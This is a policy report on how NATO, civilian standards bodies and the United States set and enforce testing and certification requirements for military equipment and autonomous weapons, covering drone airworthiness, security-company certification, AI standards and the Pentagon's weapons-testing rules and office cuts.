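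On 18 October 2024, NATO defence ministers pledged to develop common standards for military equipment, starting with ammunition. Nearly ten members, including the United States, Britain and Germany, signed a letter of intent to pay for joint work, particularly on land munitions. Officials wanted manufacturers involved from the start of each new design, and the ministers planned to ask NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, for proposals by February 2025 to modernise the whole process. Progress since then is hard to see from outside, and in January 2026 European Security & Defence still described ammunition interchangeability as an unsolved problem.

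The war at least pushed allies towards following the ammunition standard. By contrast, the prospect of a major war led the United States to drop its limit on cluster munitions and Lithuania to leave the treaty banning them. War makes a common shell more useful and a limit on weapons a greater disadvantage.

### Airworthiness limits for drones

STANAG 4671 is the clearest example of a NATO standard that sets numerical safety limits for uncrewed systems. It contains airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing military drones weighing 150 to 20,000 kilograms that regularly share airspace with other aircraft. NATO first issued it in 2009, adapting European civilian rules for small aeroplanes.

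The limits depend on how bad a failure would be. A catastrophic failure is one that could kill someone, such as an uncontrolled crash. Each kind of catastrophic failure must happen less than once per million flight hours. A hazardous failure, such as a forced landing that destroys the drone but should not kill anyone, must happen less than once per 100,000 hours. For airliners, the limit for catastrophic failures is about one per billion hours, partly because a crash can kill everyone on board.

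As with fuzes, testing alone cannot prove a failure rate of one in a million. One drone would have to fly continuously for some 340 years without such a failure, so engineers rely mainly on fault trees and component tests.

Each state's military airworthiness authority, not NATO, certifies the drones that the state operates. The authority is usually part of the same defence ministry that wants to fly them, but it still has reason to be careful because crashes would endanger the state's own population. When one state certifies that a drone meets STANAG 4671, the others that have ratified the standard are supposed to simplify their own approval for it to fly in their airspace.

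Access to airspace gives drone makers and armed forces a practical reason to comply, much as market access does for makers of bicycle helmets. The American company General Atomics designed its MQ-9B drone to meet the standard, and in 2025 Britain's Military Aviation Authority certified the British version, Protector. A drone that cannot get this certification loses much of its value. Germany cancelled its Euro Hawk reconnaissance drone in 2013, after spending more than €500 million, largely because certifying it for European airspace could have cost up to €600 million more.

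STANAG 4671 does not cover the features that make autonomous weapons controversial. It excludes weapon release, avoidance of other aircraft, and non-deterministic flight, in which the crew cannot predict what the drone will do. A drone could meet every limit in the standard and still attack the wrong vehicle, because the limits concern only whether it stays in the air or comes down safely.

### The AI certification standard

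NATO began work on rules for AI with its first AI strategy, in October 2021. Allies agreed on six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability and governability principles largely overlap with the American declaration of 2023, which also calls for testing systems for a defined use and being able to switch them off. Like the declaration, the principles set no numerical thresholds.

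In October 2022, defence ministers created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. NATO announced that the board's first task would be to write a certification standard for responsible AI, including quality controls. The board, which brought together lawyers, engineers, military officers and ethics experts from the allied countries, started work on the standard on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year. According to NATO (2023), the standard would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability.

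C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023) reports that on 28 November 2023 David van Weel, NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, still expected the standard by the end of the year. NATO is not known to have announced its completion since. The board may have finished a version that NATO keeps internal, but NATO intended the certification standard to help industry check its products and to build public trust, and it would not do so if companies could not read it.

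In autumn 2024 Matthew Johnson, who led the Pentagon's work on responsible AI, said that his team and NATO had developed a version of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an interactive checklist for people who manage AI projects. The NATO version is not public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*. A checklist helps willing managers remember what to test, but no independent body has to confirm their answers.

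Even a finished standard would have bound few weapons. Under the review board's published founding text, NATO's own bodies would have to comply with the standard once the board issued it, while allies "may choose" to use the accompanying toolkits. NATO's commands and agencies own a few surveillance aircraft and many computer systems, but almost all the alliance's weapons belong to its members.

Johnson described a reason for allies to comply anyway. If two countries aligned their processes and one certified an AI model, the other might not have to repeat the work before connecting the model to its own systems. The same incentive makes STANAG 4671 useful, and it could encourage allies to follow a common test for military AI without any sanction. Allies would have to change a great deal first, since many do not yet accept each other's tests of artillery shells, which are much simpler to assess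 than AI.

The revised AI strategy of July 2024 put more weight on testing and called for an alliance-wide system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to check that AI systems work as specified and suit their intended use. Part of it would be the test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. These are mostly universities, laboratories and military sites where companies can test their technology, and they have no power to keep a weapon out of service if it fails.

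### The push for speed

In June 2025, allies agreed on a Rapid Adoption Action Plan to get new technology into service within 24 months. NATO's usual standards process is slow by comparison, with each standard normally reviewed only once every five years. Claudio Palestini, NATO's head of innovation and technology adoption, said that drone tactics in Ukraine changed every two to three weeks on average between 2023 and 2025 (Defense News, *NATO to cultivate vetted counter-drone vendor pool for nations*, 2026).

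The plan's most visible product is a marketplace for counter-drone systems, which detect drones and jam them or shoot them down. In May 2026 NATO intended to select 18 products and then test them against standard procedures in September, so companies would win a place before NATO itself had tested their systems. In July NATO (2026) promised that systems in the marketplace would be "NATO-tested, NATO-compatible, and available for purchase".

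NATO's counter-drone marketplace opened on 5 November 2026 with 16 systems from five companies. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) runs it, and members can buy from it without holding their own tender. *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the systems were already in use in allied countries and Ukraine, and that NATO had set aside €3.1 million for further testing by nations or NATO commands. In *Procurement in one day* (2026), the trade journalist Mark Cazalet describes the products as tested and verified for particular uses, including protecting a single site, an area up to three kilometres across, a 20-kilometre stretch of border, and a moving convoy.

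It is unclear whether NATO had tested all 16 systems by the launch or relied on their record in service. Use in Ukraine is valuable evidence, arguably better than a range trial, because the enemy there is trying to defeat the system. But it does not produce a failure rate that buyers can compare across products, and the companies mostly control what becomes public.

NATO separately plans to make testing more consistent through six "innovation ranges" in Latvia, Estonia, Finland, Sweden, Italy and the Netherlands. A system that goes through an agreed test there will earn an "innovation badge". UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter-drone marketplace* quotes a senior NATO official as saying that the badge is "not a certification" but a trusted party's assurance of how the system performs. Observers from another range are expected to attend the tests so that all six use the same methods.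 Britain, the Netherlands and Latvia are helping NATO adapt these methods from a European civilian standard for testing counter-drone equipment.

The badge suits AI better than a traditional certificate in some ways, because it applies only to the exact configuration that the range tested. A company that changes its system significantly has to return for a new test. As of May 2026, NATO and its members were still negotiating how large a change would require one. That threshold is difficult to set for software, because a small update to a model that recognises targets can alter its behaviour in conditions where it previously worked. The first badges were due in September 2026, but NATO is not known to have announced any.

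Much of NATO's testing also checks whether systems can work together. Before an exercise in Latvia in August 2026, NATO tested whether companies' products could connect securely and exchange data using common standards (NCIA, 2026). Troops then tried the best performers in realistic conditions during the exercise. These tests make sense for counter-drone systems, which have to share warnings quickly, but they do not set a limit on how often a system may fire at the wrong aircraft.

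Allies can also buy outside the marketplace. NATO (2026) describes it as an addition to national marketplaces and other ways of buying, and Poland had already committed to buying from a similar American scheme. An ally in a hurry can therefore buy a system without a badge. The alliance expects its members to spend more than $40 billion on counter-drone equipment over five years.

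## What have civilian standards and certification bodies achieved in the military field?

Civilian standards have changed how some armed contractors run their businesses and how engineers write the software that controls military aircraft. In both cases, a government buyer or an aviation regulator could reject those who did not comply. No buyer or regulator in defence enforces the newer civilian standards for AI in this way, and none of these standards is known to have changed a weapon or how an armed force uses one.

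### How security companies came to need a certificate

Private security companies, which guard bases, convoys, embassies and oilfields, often with rifles, are the clearest case of armed actors that submit to civilian certification. Many were hired for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Private Security Contractors* (2021), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts the number of the Pentagon's armed security contractors in Afghanistan at about 3,100 in 2009 and 16,400 in 2010. The wars also damaged the industry's reputation, especially in September 2007, when guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad.

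Over the next eight years governments, companies and standards bodies produced four documents, each easier to audit than the one before:

- **The Montreux Document (2008).** Switzerland and the ICRC led the drafting. It restates the duties that states already have under international law when they hire or host such companies, and adds good practices. It is not binding. By 2021, 57 countries supported it, including the United States.
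- **The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers (2010).** This is a set of principles for the companies themselves. More than 500 had signed it by the end of 2012, when signing involved no audit.
- **PSC.1 (March 2012).** ASIS, a security trade association, wrote this American national standard with money from the Pentagon. It turned the principles into requirements that an auditor can check.
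- **ISO 18788 (September 2015).** This is the international counterpart of PSC.1. ISO's *Management system for private security operations* (2015) is still in its first edition, which ISO confirmed in 2021.

The Pentagon paid for the standard before it began buying from certified firms. The industry did not develop the standard on its own initiative, as makers of telephones or screws might.

PSC.1 and ISO 18788 are management system standards, so an auditor checks how a company recruits, screens and trains its guards, and how it reports a shooting. A laboratory can test a bicycle helmet directly, but an auditor will rarely see how a guard behaves at a checkpoint. The certificate names the services, sites and areas it covers, according to *Guidance for Certification Bodies Certifying the Management Systems of Private Security Companies*, written for auditors by UKAS, the British national accreditation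 body. The guidance also provides for places where an audit would put the company's operations at intolerable risk, which are likely to be the places where guards are most tempted to shoot.

### Who checks the companies, and who checks the auditors

The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), founded in Geneva in 2013, oversees the code. Governments, companies and civil society groups each hold a third of the seats on its board. To become a certified member, a company first needs a certificate to PSC.1, ISO 18788 or the maritime standard ISO 28007 from an auditor that ICoCA accepts. It must then meet ICoCA's additional requirements, because the three standards cover only part of the code.

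Few accreditors check whether auditors understand armed security. ICoCA's *Accepted Certification Bodies* names four national accreditors that assess auditors specifically for ISO 18788, and one, the British UKAS, that does so for the maritime standard. Seven of the accepted auditors have this specific accreditation. Twelve others have only a general accreditation to certify management systems, which shows that they are competent and impartial but not that they know the field. ICoCA interviews their staff to fill the gap. It attributes this arrangement to the "limited global uptake" of the standards. Few national accreditors will set up a scheme for a handful of customers, and an AI weapons standard would start with even fewer.

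### What the buyers required

The Pentagon added PSC.1 to its contracts in January 2015 and accepted ISO 18788 as an alternative in June 2016. The current clause, *Defense Contractors Performing Private Security Functions Outside the United States* (2023), applies in areas of combat, peace operations and some exercises. If a contractor breaks it, the contracting officer can order the company to replace guards at its own expense, cut or recover its award fees, and record the failure in databases that other federal buyers consult. Contractors must include the same terms in their subcontracts.

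However, the clause requires contractors to comply with a standard but not to hold a certificate. When the Department of Defense consulted on the 2016 change, one respondent proposed requiring contractors to demonstrate their compliance, but the department left the text unchanged. Officials told GAO that companies show compliance by getting certified, and contracting officers may require certification but don't have to.

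The Pentagon then did not keep reliable track of which security contractors were certified. GAO found that about 12% of deployed contractors with the job title "security guard" worked for companies missing from the department's own list of certified firms. That figure is rough, since people with eight other job titles may also do security work. The department could not readily identify which of its contractors were armed. Army and Air Force contracting officials could not recall the government suspending or barring any security company from contracts. In January 2026, more than four years after GAO made its three recommendations, all of them were still open, although the Pentagon had by then put a senior logistics official in charge of oversight.

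Britain relied more on persuasion. In *Private Security Companies*, a December 2012 statement to Parliament, Foreign Office minister Simmonds named PSC.1 as the applicable standard for British firms working on land in dangerous places abroad. Auditors accredited by UKAS would check compliance. He called the system voluntary and did not promise that the government would buy only from certified firms. He also wanted to ensure that British companies did not lose business by raising their standards, which explains why Britain pushed for an international version.

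Other buyers have done more to spread the certificate in recent years. ICoCA had 34 certified companies in January 2021. By the end of October 2025 it had 85, plus 92 at lower levels of membership, according to ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025). ICoCA's *Q1* (2026), the minutes of an April board meeting, counts 189 companies, more than half of them certified, and attributes the growth largely to tenders in markets such as Iraq and Somalia. Clients account for about 90% of the demand. Swiss embassies write ICoCA certification into contracts, and every security company on the East African oil pipeline in which TotalEnergies is a partner must be a member. Some companies stay at the lower level because their clients don't ask for more.

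### Conduct on the ground

The evidence that certified companies behave better is weak. *Private Military and Security Companies and Gendered Human Rights Challenges* (MacLeod and van Amstel, 2022) reviews the public documents of all 34 companies certified at the start of 2021. Eight had published nothing about human rights, and another three had no proper human rights policy. Seven had no procedure for outsiders to complain, although ICoCA requires one. Only 13 mentioned sexual exploitation or sexual violence, which the code addresses explicitly. Many of the complaint procedures consisted of an email address, sometimes behind a broken link and only in English.

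*Certifying Private Security Companies* (2019), by Sorcha MacLeod and Rebecca DeWinter-Schmitt, had found similar gaps. Three years later, MacLeod and van Amstel found little improvement, and the most recently certified companies seemed to have the worst problems. They asked why auditors had passed these companies. Their method is limited, since a company can have a poor website and disciplined guards, or the reverse. But publishing a complaints procedure is one of the cheapest requirements to meet, and an outsider can check it online. If auditors miss its absence, it is hard to be confident that they catch problems in the field.

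ICoCA carried out its first field-based review in December 2024, eleven years after it was founded. UN human rights experts had alleged abuses at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, where a certified company holds the security contract. ICoCA's team interviewed guards, managers, police and local residents, and reported no credible evidence against the company. It did not investigate the state police, who also operate around the mine. The review is better evidence than a policy document, but it covers a single site and was done by an association that the company belongs to.

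Surveys of guards suggest why a sound management system may not be enough. ICoCA's *When the Abused Becomes the Abuser* (2023) draws on surveys of nearly 400 security workers around the world and nearly 3,000 more in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Of those surveyed in Kenya, 96% worked 12-hour days and half worked seven days a week. The report concludes that poor working conditions make guards less willing to respect the law. It also finds that clients choose companies largely on cost, so the buyers who ask for a certificate may also be driving down the wages that good conduct depends on. The surveys rely on self-reports and do not compare certified firms with others.

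No known study has made that comparison using records of shootings or abuse. A fall in incidents would not show that certification worked either, because the Pentagon's security force in Afghanistan had shrunk to about 1,500 by early 2021, and fewer guards would cause fewer incidents under any standard. The evidence supports at most that certification changed which companies could bid for some contracts and made them write down procedures, which they may or may not follow.

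### The Wagner Group and others outside the system

China was among the 17 states that first backed the Montreux Document, but Russia was not. ICoCA has ten member governments, which include neither China nor Russia.

Russia's Wagner Group fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI calls it one of Russia's "semi-state security forces", which worked closely with the army and intelligence services although Russian law ostensibly bans private companies from selling combat services. ICoCA's *Modern Mercenaries*, a case study of Wagner in the Central African Republic, distinguishes it from private security companies. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2025) blames Wagner and similar forces for many war crimes after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and considers the Montreux Document and other non-binding rules insufficient.

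Wagner had no reason to seek certification, because its customers, the Russian state and governments that wanted fighters quickly, did not ask for it. After its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, mutinied and died in 2023, the Russian defence ministry absorbed much of the organisation. Certification helps companies that compete for cautious clients, but the worst actors can work for other clients. The same would probably be true of AI weapons, since a state that wants an untested drone will find a seller or build one itself.

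### The international committee on AI

ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. It writes general AI standards and advises other committees that apply AI in their own fields. China, Russia and the United States each have one vote. The American standards body runs the secretariat, the committee first met in Beijing, and its first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for the Chinese company Huawei at the time. Russia has been less prominent. All three countries also take part in the CCW's expert group, but SC 42 has kept publishing standards while the CCW argued over its mandate.

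It could do so partly because its subjects are less contentious. Most of its standards are coordination rules or advice on good management:

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Terms and concepts | Which systems a law should restrict |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages its AI, including risk and impact assessments | Whether any particular system works |
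| ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) | How to measure the performance of software that sorts things into classes | How many errors are too many |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Mathematical methods for checking that a neural network's output stays stable when its input changes slightly | Which changes an enemy might cause |

The committee did not write these documents for military use, but they do not exclude it. A drone maker could use TS 4213 to count how often its software mistakes a bus for a lorry full of troops, and a defence ministry could require the method in a contract.

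ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard most similar to those for security companies, because under both an auditor certifies the organisation. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate could not help either side in the company's later dispute with the Pentagon, because it covers how Anthropic manages its work, not how reliable Claude is as a weapon.

Even the standard on AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989, could complicate the CCW talks in Geneva. It reserves the word "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goals or its intended field of use without outside control. A system that carries out its whole mission without intervention is only fully automated. By that definition, a munition that circles over an area, picks a tank and dives on it is not autonomous. China took a similarly narrow view in a 2018 paper to the CCW, which limited the concept to weapons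 that, among other things, could not be stopped once launched and could learn beyond human expectations. The engineers who wrote the standard were defining terms for all kinds of software and did not intend to exempt weapons from regulation, but a government that wanted to exempt its own could cite a respected international standard in support.

### European law and the drone operator

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private firm. The act would otherwise have been the obvious way to give AI standards legal force in defence. The reasons given in the recitals are that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that the law of war is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. Because the exemption covers only exclusive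 use, a firm that sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force must still meet the act's requirements for the police version. Some military products will therefore benefit incidentally from civilian testing.

The European Defence Agency, through which EU governments cooperate on military equipment, has instead offered guidance, which it cannot compel its members to follow. One of its working groups wrote a white paper on trustworthy AI, and an annex, the agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), follows an imaginary soldier who pilots armed drones by video. Jamming often cuts the link in the last seconds of an attack, so her new drone can finish the approach by itself.

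The annex describes specific things that could go wrong. The drone can't tell friend from foe, because both armies use similar vehicles and its processor is too small, so the operator must not switch on the autonomous mode while flying over her own side. She has to confirm the mode and then the target. Enemy personnel carriers are approaching fast through clouds of dust, which may confuse the software, and a colleague who attacked manually has just lost his signal. She switches the mode on and confirms. The picture cuts out several hundred metres from the target, farther out than she has ever seen happen, and after that nobody can call off the attack. A teammate watching through another drone tells her that it hit.

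The working group concludes that a human cannot stay in control of this weapon during its final approach. Human control has to come earlier, through rules of engagement and training on what the software can and cannot do. The group also notes that the operator had little information, and that an estimate of the drone's chance of hitting the target in those conditions would have helped her. Testing to a standard could supply that estimate, provided the drone was tested in dust. The annex recommends such standards and common metrics but does not provide any.

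The paper is less convincing about the benefits. It suggests that such a drone could spare lives because its makers could instruct it to attack only infrastructure and hold back when it detects people, but the target in the paper's example is an armoured personnel carrier, which is built to carry people.

### A white paper by engineers

The IEEE, a professional body for electrical and electronic engineers, writes many of the standards behind everyday technology, including Wi-Fi. In October 2024 its standards association published *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, which deals with autonomous and intelligent systems in defence. The framework covers a system's entire life and identifies the technical points that people have to settle to meet legal requirements, inform the ethical debate and determine who is responsible. It builds on the association's general work on ethics from 2019 and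 a 2021 paper on autonomous weapons by an independent group.

The European drone shows why an approach that covers a system's whole life makes sense. Engineers chose the small processor years before the flight. A procurement officer accepted a weapon that could not distinguish friend from foe, somebody picked the terrain for its trials, and a commander wrote the rules for switching on the autonomous mode. A later software update could alter the drone's behaviour without the operator noticing. If the drone had hit the operator's own side, an inquiry into only her final confirmation would have missed most of the decisions that caused the strike.

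But a white paper is made and used differently from a standard. The association's board must first authorise a project to write an IEEE standard. A working group then drafts the text, which goes to a ballot in which at least 75% of the voters must respond and at least 75% of those who take a side must approve. A white paper needs no such ballot. It also has no requirements in the strict sense, so a company cannot claim to conform to it and an auditor has nothing to check. In September 2025, almost a year after the paper's publication, IEEE listed no standard by the group that wrote it and no authorised project to write one.

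### Aviation and the regulator's veto

Civilian standards have influenced military equipment most in aviation. Engineers who write software for airliners follow a standard called DO-178C, which American and European regulators accept as a way to show that the software is safe. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more evidence the engineers need. For the most critical functions, they have to trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test every decision in the code and each condition within it. Military airworthiness authorities often use the same standard for their own aircraft. When European governments ordered the A400M military transport, they had Airbus put it through civil certification as well, and the EU's aviation safety agency approved it in 2013.

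This works because airworthiness is an own-safety rule with an inspector, who can keep an aircraft on the ground.

Machine learning does not fit the method. A neural network consists of millions of numerical values acquired in training and a short program that multiplies numbers. A few test images can exercise every line of the program but reveal almost nothing about whether the network will recognise a runway in fog. No single value corresponds to a written requirement. In 2019 two industry bodies, the American SAE and the European EUROCAE, set up joint committees, G-34 and WG-114, to find another way to certify machine learning. The committees published a list of the problems in 2021.

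Their planned standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, shifts attention from code to data. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and measure performance across them. The committees kept the scope narrow by starting with models that are trained beforehand and do not keep learning in flight. The standard was still in draft in 2025, six years after work began, even though the committees included regulators and manufacturers with a shared interest in avoiding crashes.

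The finished standard might well reach military aircraft, since defence ministries and their suppliers already know the system it belongs to. It would apply to a camera that helps a drone find the runway but not to one that finds targets, because targeting falls outside airworthiness rules, as weapon release does in NATO's standard for drones. No outside regulator can ground a weapon for recognising targets badly. A defence ministry that wanted such a check would have to create an internal regulator and comply when it refused approval.

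## What testing do the main military powers require of autonomous systems?

The United States has something close to an internal regulator, an independent weapons tester that Congress set up inside the Pentagon in 1983. The Pentagon also has the most detailed published rules on testing autonomous weapons. But the defence secretary cut the tester's staff by about two-thirds in 2025, and the government has since pressed to field weapons faster. Britain has published a general policy on military AI. China and Russia have told other governments that humans will stay in control of their autonomous weapons, but neither has published rules that show how it tests them.

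### The American directive

Directive 3000.09 has been the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that choose their own targets and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets an operator has chosen. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines or systems that are not weapons, so it does not apply to headquarters software that recommends targets, even if the commander almost always accepts the recommendation.

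The testing rules apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon:

- **Realistic trials.** Testers must check that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They also have to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
- **Limits on time and area.** The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it has to break off or ask an operator.
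- **Deactivation.** Trained operators need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.
- **Retesting.** After the first operational trials, testers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. If an update gives the weapon a new mode of operation, that mode needs its own tests.

The directive defines failure broadly, counting jamming, decoys, human error and unforeseen battlefield situations as causes. A maker therefore could not exclude awkward cases as easily as the M85's manufacturer excluded unarmed duds. But the directive does not set a pass mark. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the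 Pentagon has not published any.

The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence". Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the original, calls the new wording softer in commentary published by CNAS (2023). The new wording is also more accurate, since no number of trials can guarantee how a weapon will behave. But two officials can look at the same results and disagree about whether the confidence is sufficient.

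### Who reviews the weapons, and who can waive the review

Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before a weapon enters service, the reviewers must verify that it has been tested under realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it goes wrong, that someone is monitoring it for changes, and that lawyers have reviewed it. All the reviewers belong to the department that wants the weapon, and one is in charge of buying weapons.

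Several kinds of weapon do not need this review. The main exemption is for defences that operators supervise and that fire at objects, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The exemption makes sense because people react too slowly to stop a salvo one missile at a time. But such defences can fail, as in 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Exempt weapons must still go through the tests.

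A developer can also avoid the review by describing a weapon as semi-autonomous. Under the directive's definitions, an operator who sends a drone against a particular column of tanks has selected the target. If the operator tells the same drone to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley, the drone selects the target. The hardware and software could be identical in both cases, so the classification depends on the intended use. Commanders may not use a weapon outside its approved category without a review, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a commander had done so.

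The deputy defence secretary can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) considers this one of the directive's significant loopholes. The waiver covers the approvals but not the separate chapter on testing, so a weapon that skips the review should still undergo trials.

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the review. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one (Breaking Defense, 2023). The outlet suggested that either no programme had the features that trigger a review or officials had waived it. The Pentagon has not published a list of approvals since.

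### The severity grid

The directive also tells designers to follow MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard for equipment ranging from lorries to missiles. The standard defines risk as a combination of how severe a mishap would be and how likely it is. A programme lists the hazards of a design and places each one on a grid by severity and likelihood. The probabilities below come from the standard's appendix and refer to the life of one item.

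| Probability | Catastrophic (death) | Critical (permanent partial disability) | Marginal (lost working days) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
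| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose a drone has a 1 in 200 chance, over its service life, of killing a member of its own launch crew. That risk is rated high. If engineers add a lock that reduces the chance to 1 in 2,000, the rating drops to serious. The rating determines who has to accept the remaining risk, but no rating automatically stops a weapon. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, while a high one goes to the service's top acquisition official.

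For software, the standard replaces the probability of failure with the amount of control the software has, because engineers cannot estimate from past records how likely software is to fail. The strictest category covers software that controls dangerous hardware when nobody could intervene in time to prevent an accident, as with an autonomous weapon in its final approach. If a failure could kill someone, the programme has to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. Reading a neural network's code reveals little about what the network will recognise, which is also a problem for the aviation standard DO-178C.

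Safety offices have mostly used the grid for accidents that hurt a military's own people. The standard's definition of a mishap includes unintentional deaths in general, so a programme could also use the grid to rate the risk of mistakenly attacking a civilian bus. The probability of such an attack would be much harder to estimate than for a fuze, because it depends on where the enemy is, what the civilians are doing and who is trying to deceive the weapon.

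### Guidance on testing AI

Pentagon officials and researchers have tried to turn these broad rules into guidance that test engineers can use. CNA (2021), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, collected 565 questions about the risks of handing decisions to autonomous systems from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. Officials can reword each question as a contract requirement, and commanders can use the list as a checklist before an operation. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

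*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by staff from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, proposes that each programme make a written argument for its system. The central claim would be that the system will do its job within a defined scope without unacceptable risk. The programme would gather evidence for the claim, and somebody with authority would have to accept it. The claim would lapse unless the programme kept testing, because AI can fail unexpectedly when the software or its surroundings change.

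Kapusta and colleagues explain that present checks could miss a fault because separate teams test performance, safety and cybersecurity. The security team may look only for familiar software flaws, while the safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither may notice that a pattern painted on a wall could make the robot move dangerously. They acknowledge that testers often need more data than they can feasibly collect. Their paper is a proposal that programmes do not have to follow.

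### The cuts to the test office

The Pentagon's independent tester, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created it after troops in Vietnam received M16 rifles that jammed and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees the standards for realistic trials of autonomous weapons and judges whether the weapons on its oversight list have met them.

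On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within a week. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says that the office performed redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The law still requires operational trials, and the armed services run most of them. The office mainly provides a second opinion from people who do not work for the service that wants the weapon.

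According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the number of authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO attributes the shorter list to several factors, not only the staff cuts.

In August 2026, two Democratic members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, sent Hegseth a letter that quotes more of the audit (Senator Warren's office, 2026). According to the letter, some staff had to oversee weapons outside their expertise, and for about two months staff lacked access to the test data their contractor had managed. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, and reported that as of May 2026 the Pentagon had given no justification for the cuts. Warren and Norcross oppose the administration, but the findings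 they quote come from Congress's non-partisan auditor.

Autonomous weapons are especially likely to go without the office's oversight, because the Pentagon wants many of them quickly. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route. Two years earlier, Congress had given it $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes. The testing chapter of Directive 3000.09 still applies to autonomous weapons bought this way, but where the office isn't overseeing a programme, nobody outside the services would routinely check the results.

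The public has also lost easy access to the office's findings. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO, a watchdog group that found the files still online at their old addresses in mid-August. The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. A Russian state news site, relaying Bloomberg, reported that officials feared adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses (Теляшев (2026), in *Пентагон удалил рассекреченные данные о военных испытаниях за 25 лет*). The fear is plausible, since AI makes it easy to search thousands of pages for patterns, but US law requires an unclassified annual report, and the office had published these reports on the understanding that they were safe to release.

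### Changes of policy in 2026

The United States spent 2026 reorganising to adopt autonomous weapons faster, while leaving Directive 3000.09 in place. Hegseth's January AI strategy listed testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding, and set up a board that could waive requirements not written into law. In June President Trump directed the military to speed up its use of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In July Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). The new Autonomous Warfare Command was still taking shape in December, when an internal memo set deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

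Congress has considered moving in the other direction. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the directive's review into law and specify criteria for testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would also create a repository of failures and near misses and require weapons to record how they selected targets. The bill would make the test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected. The same year, the administration asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

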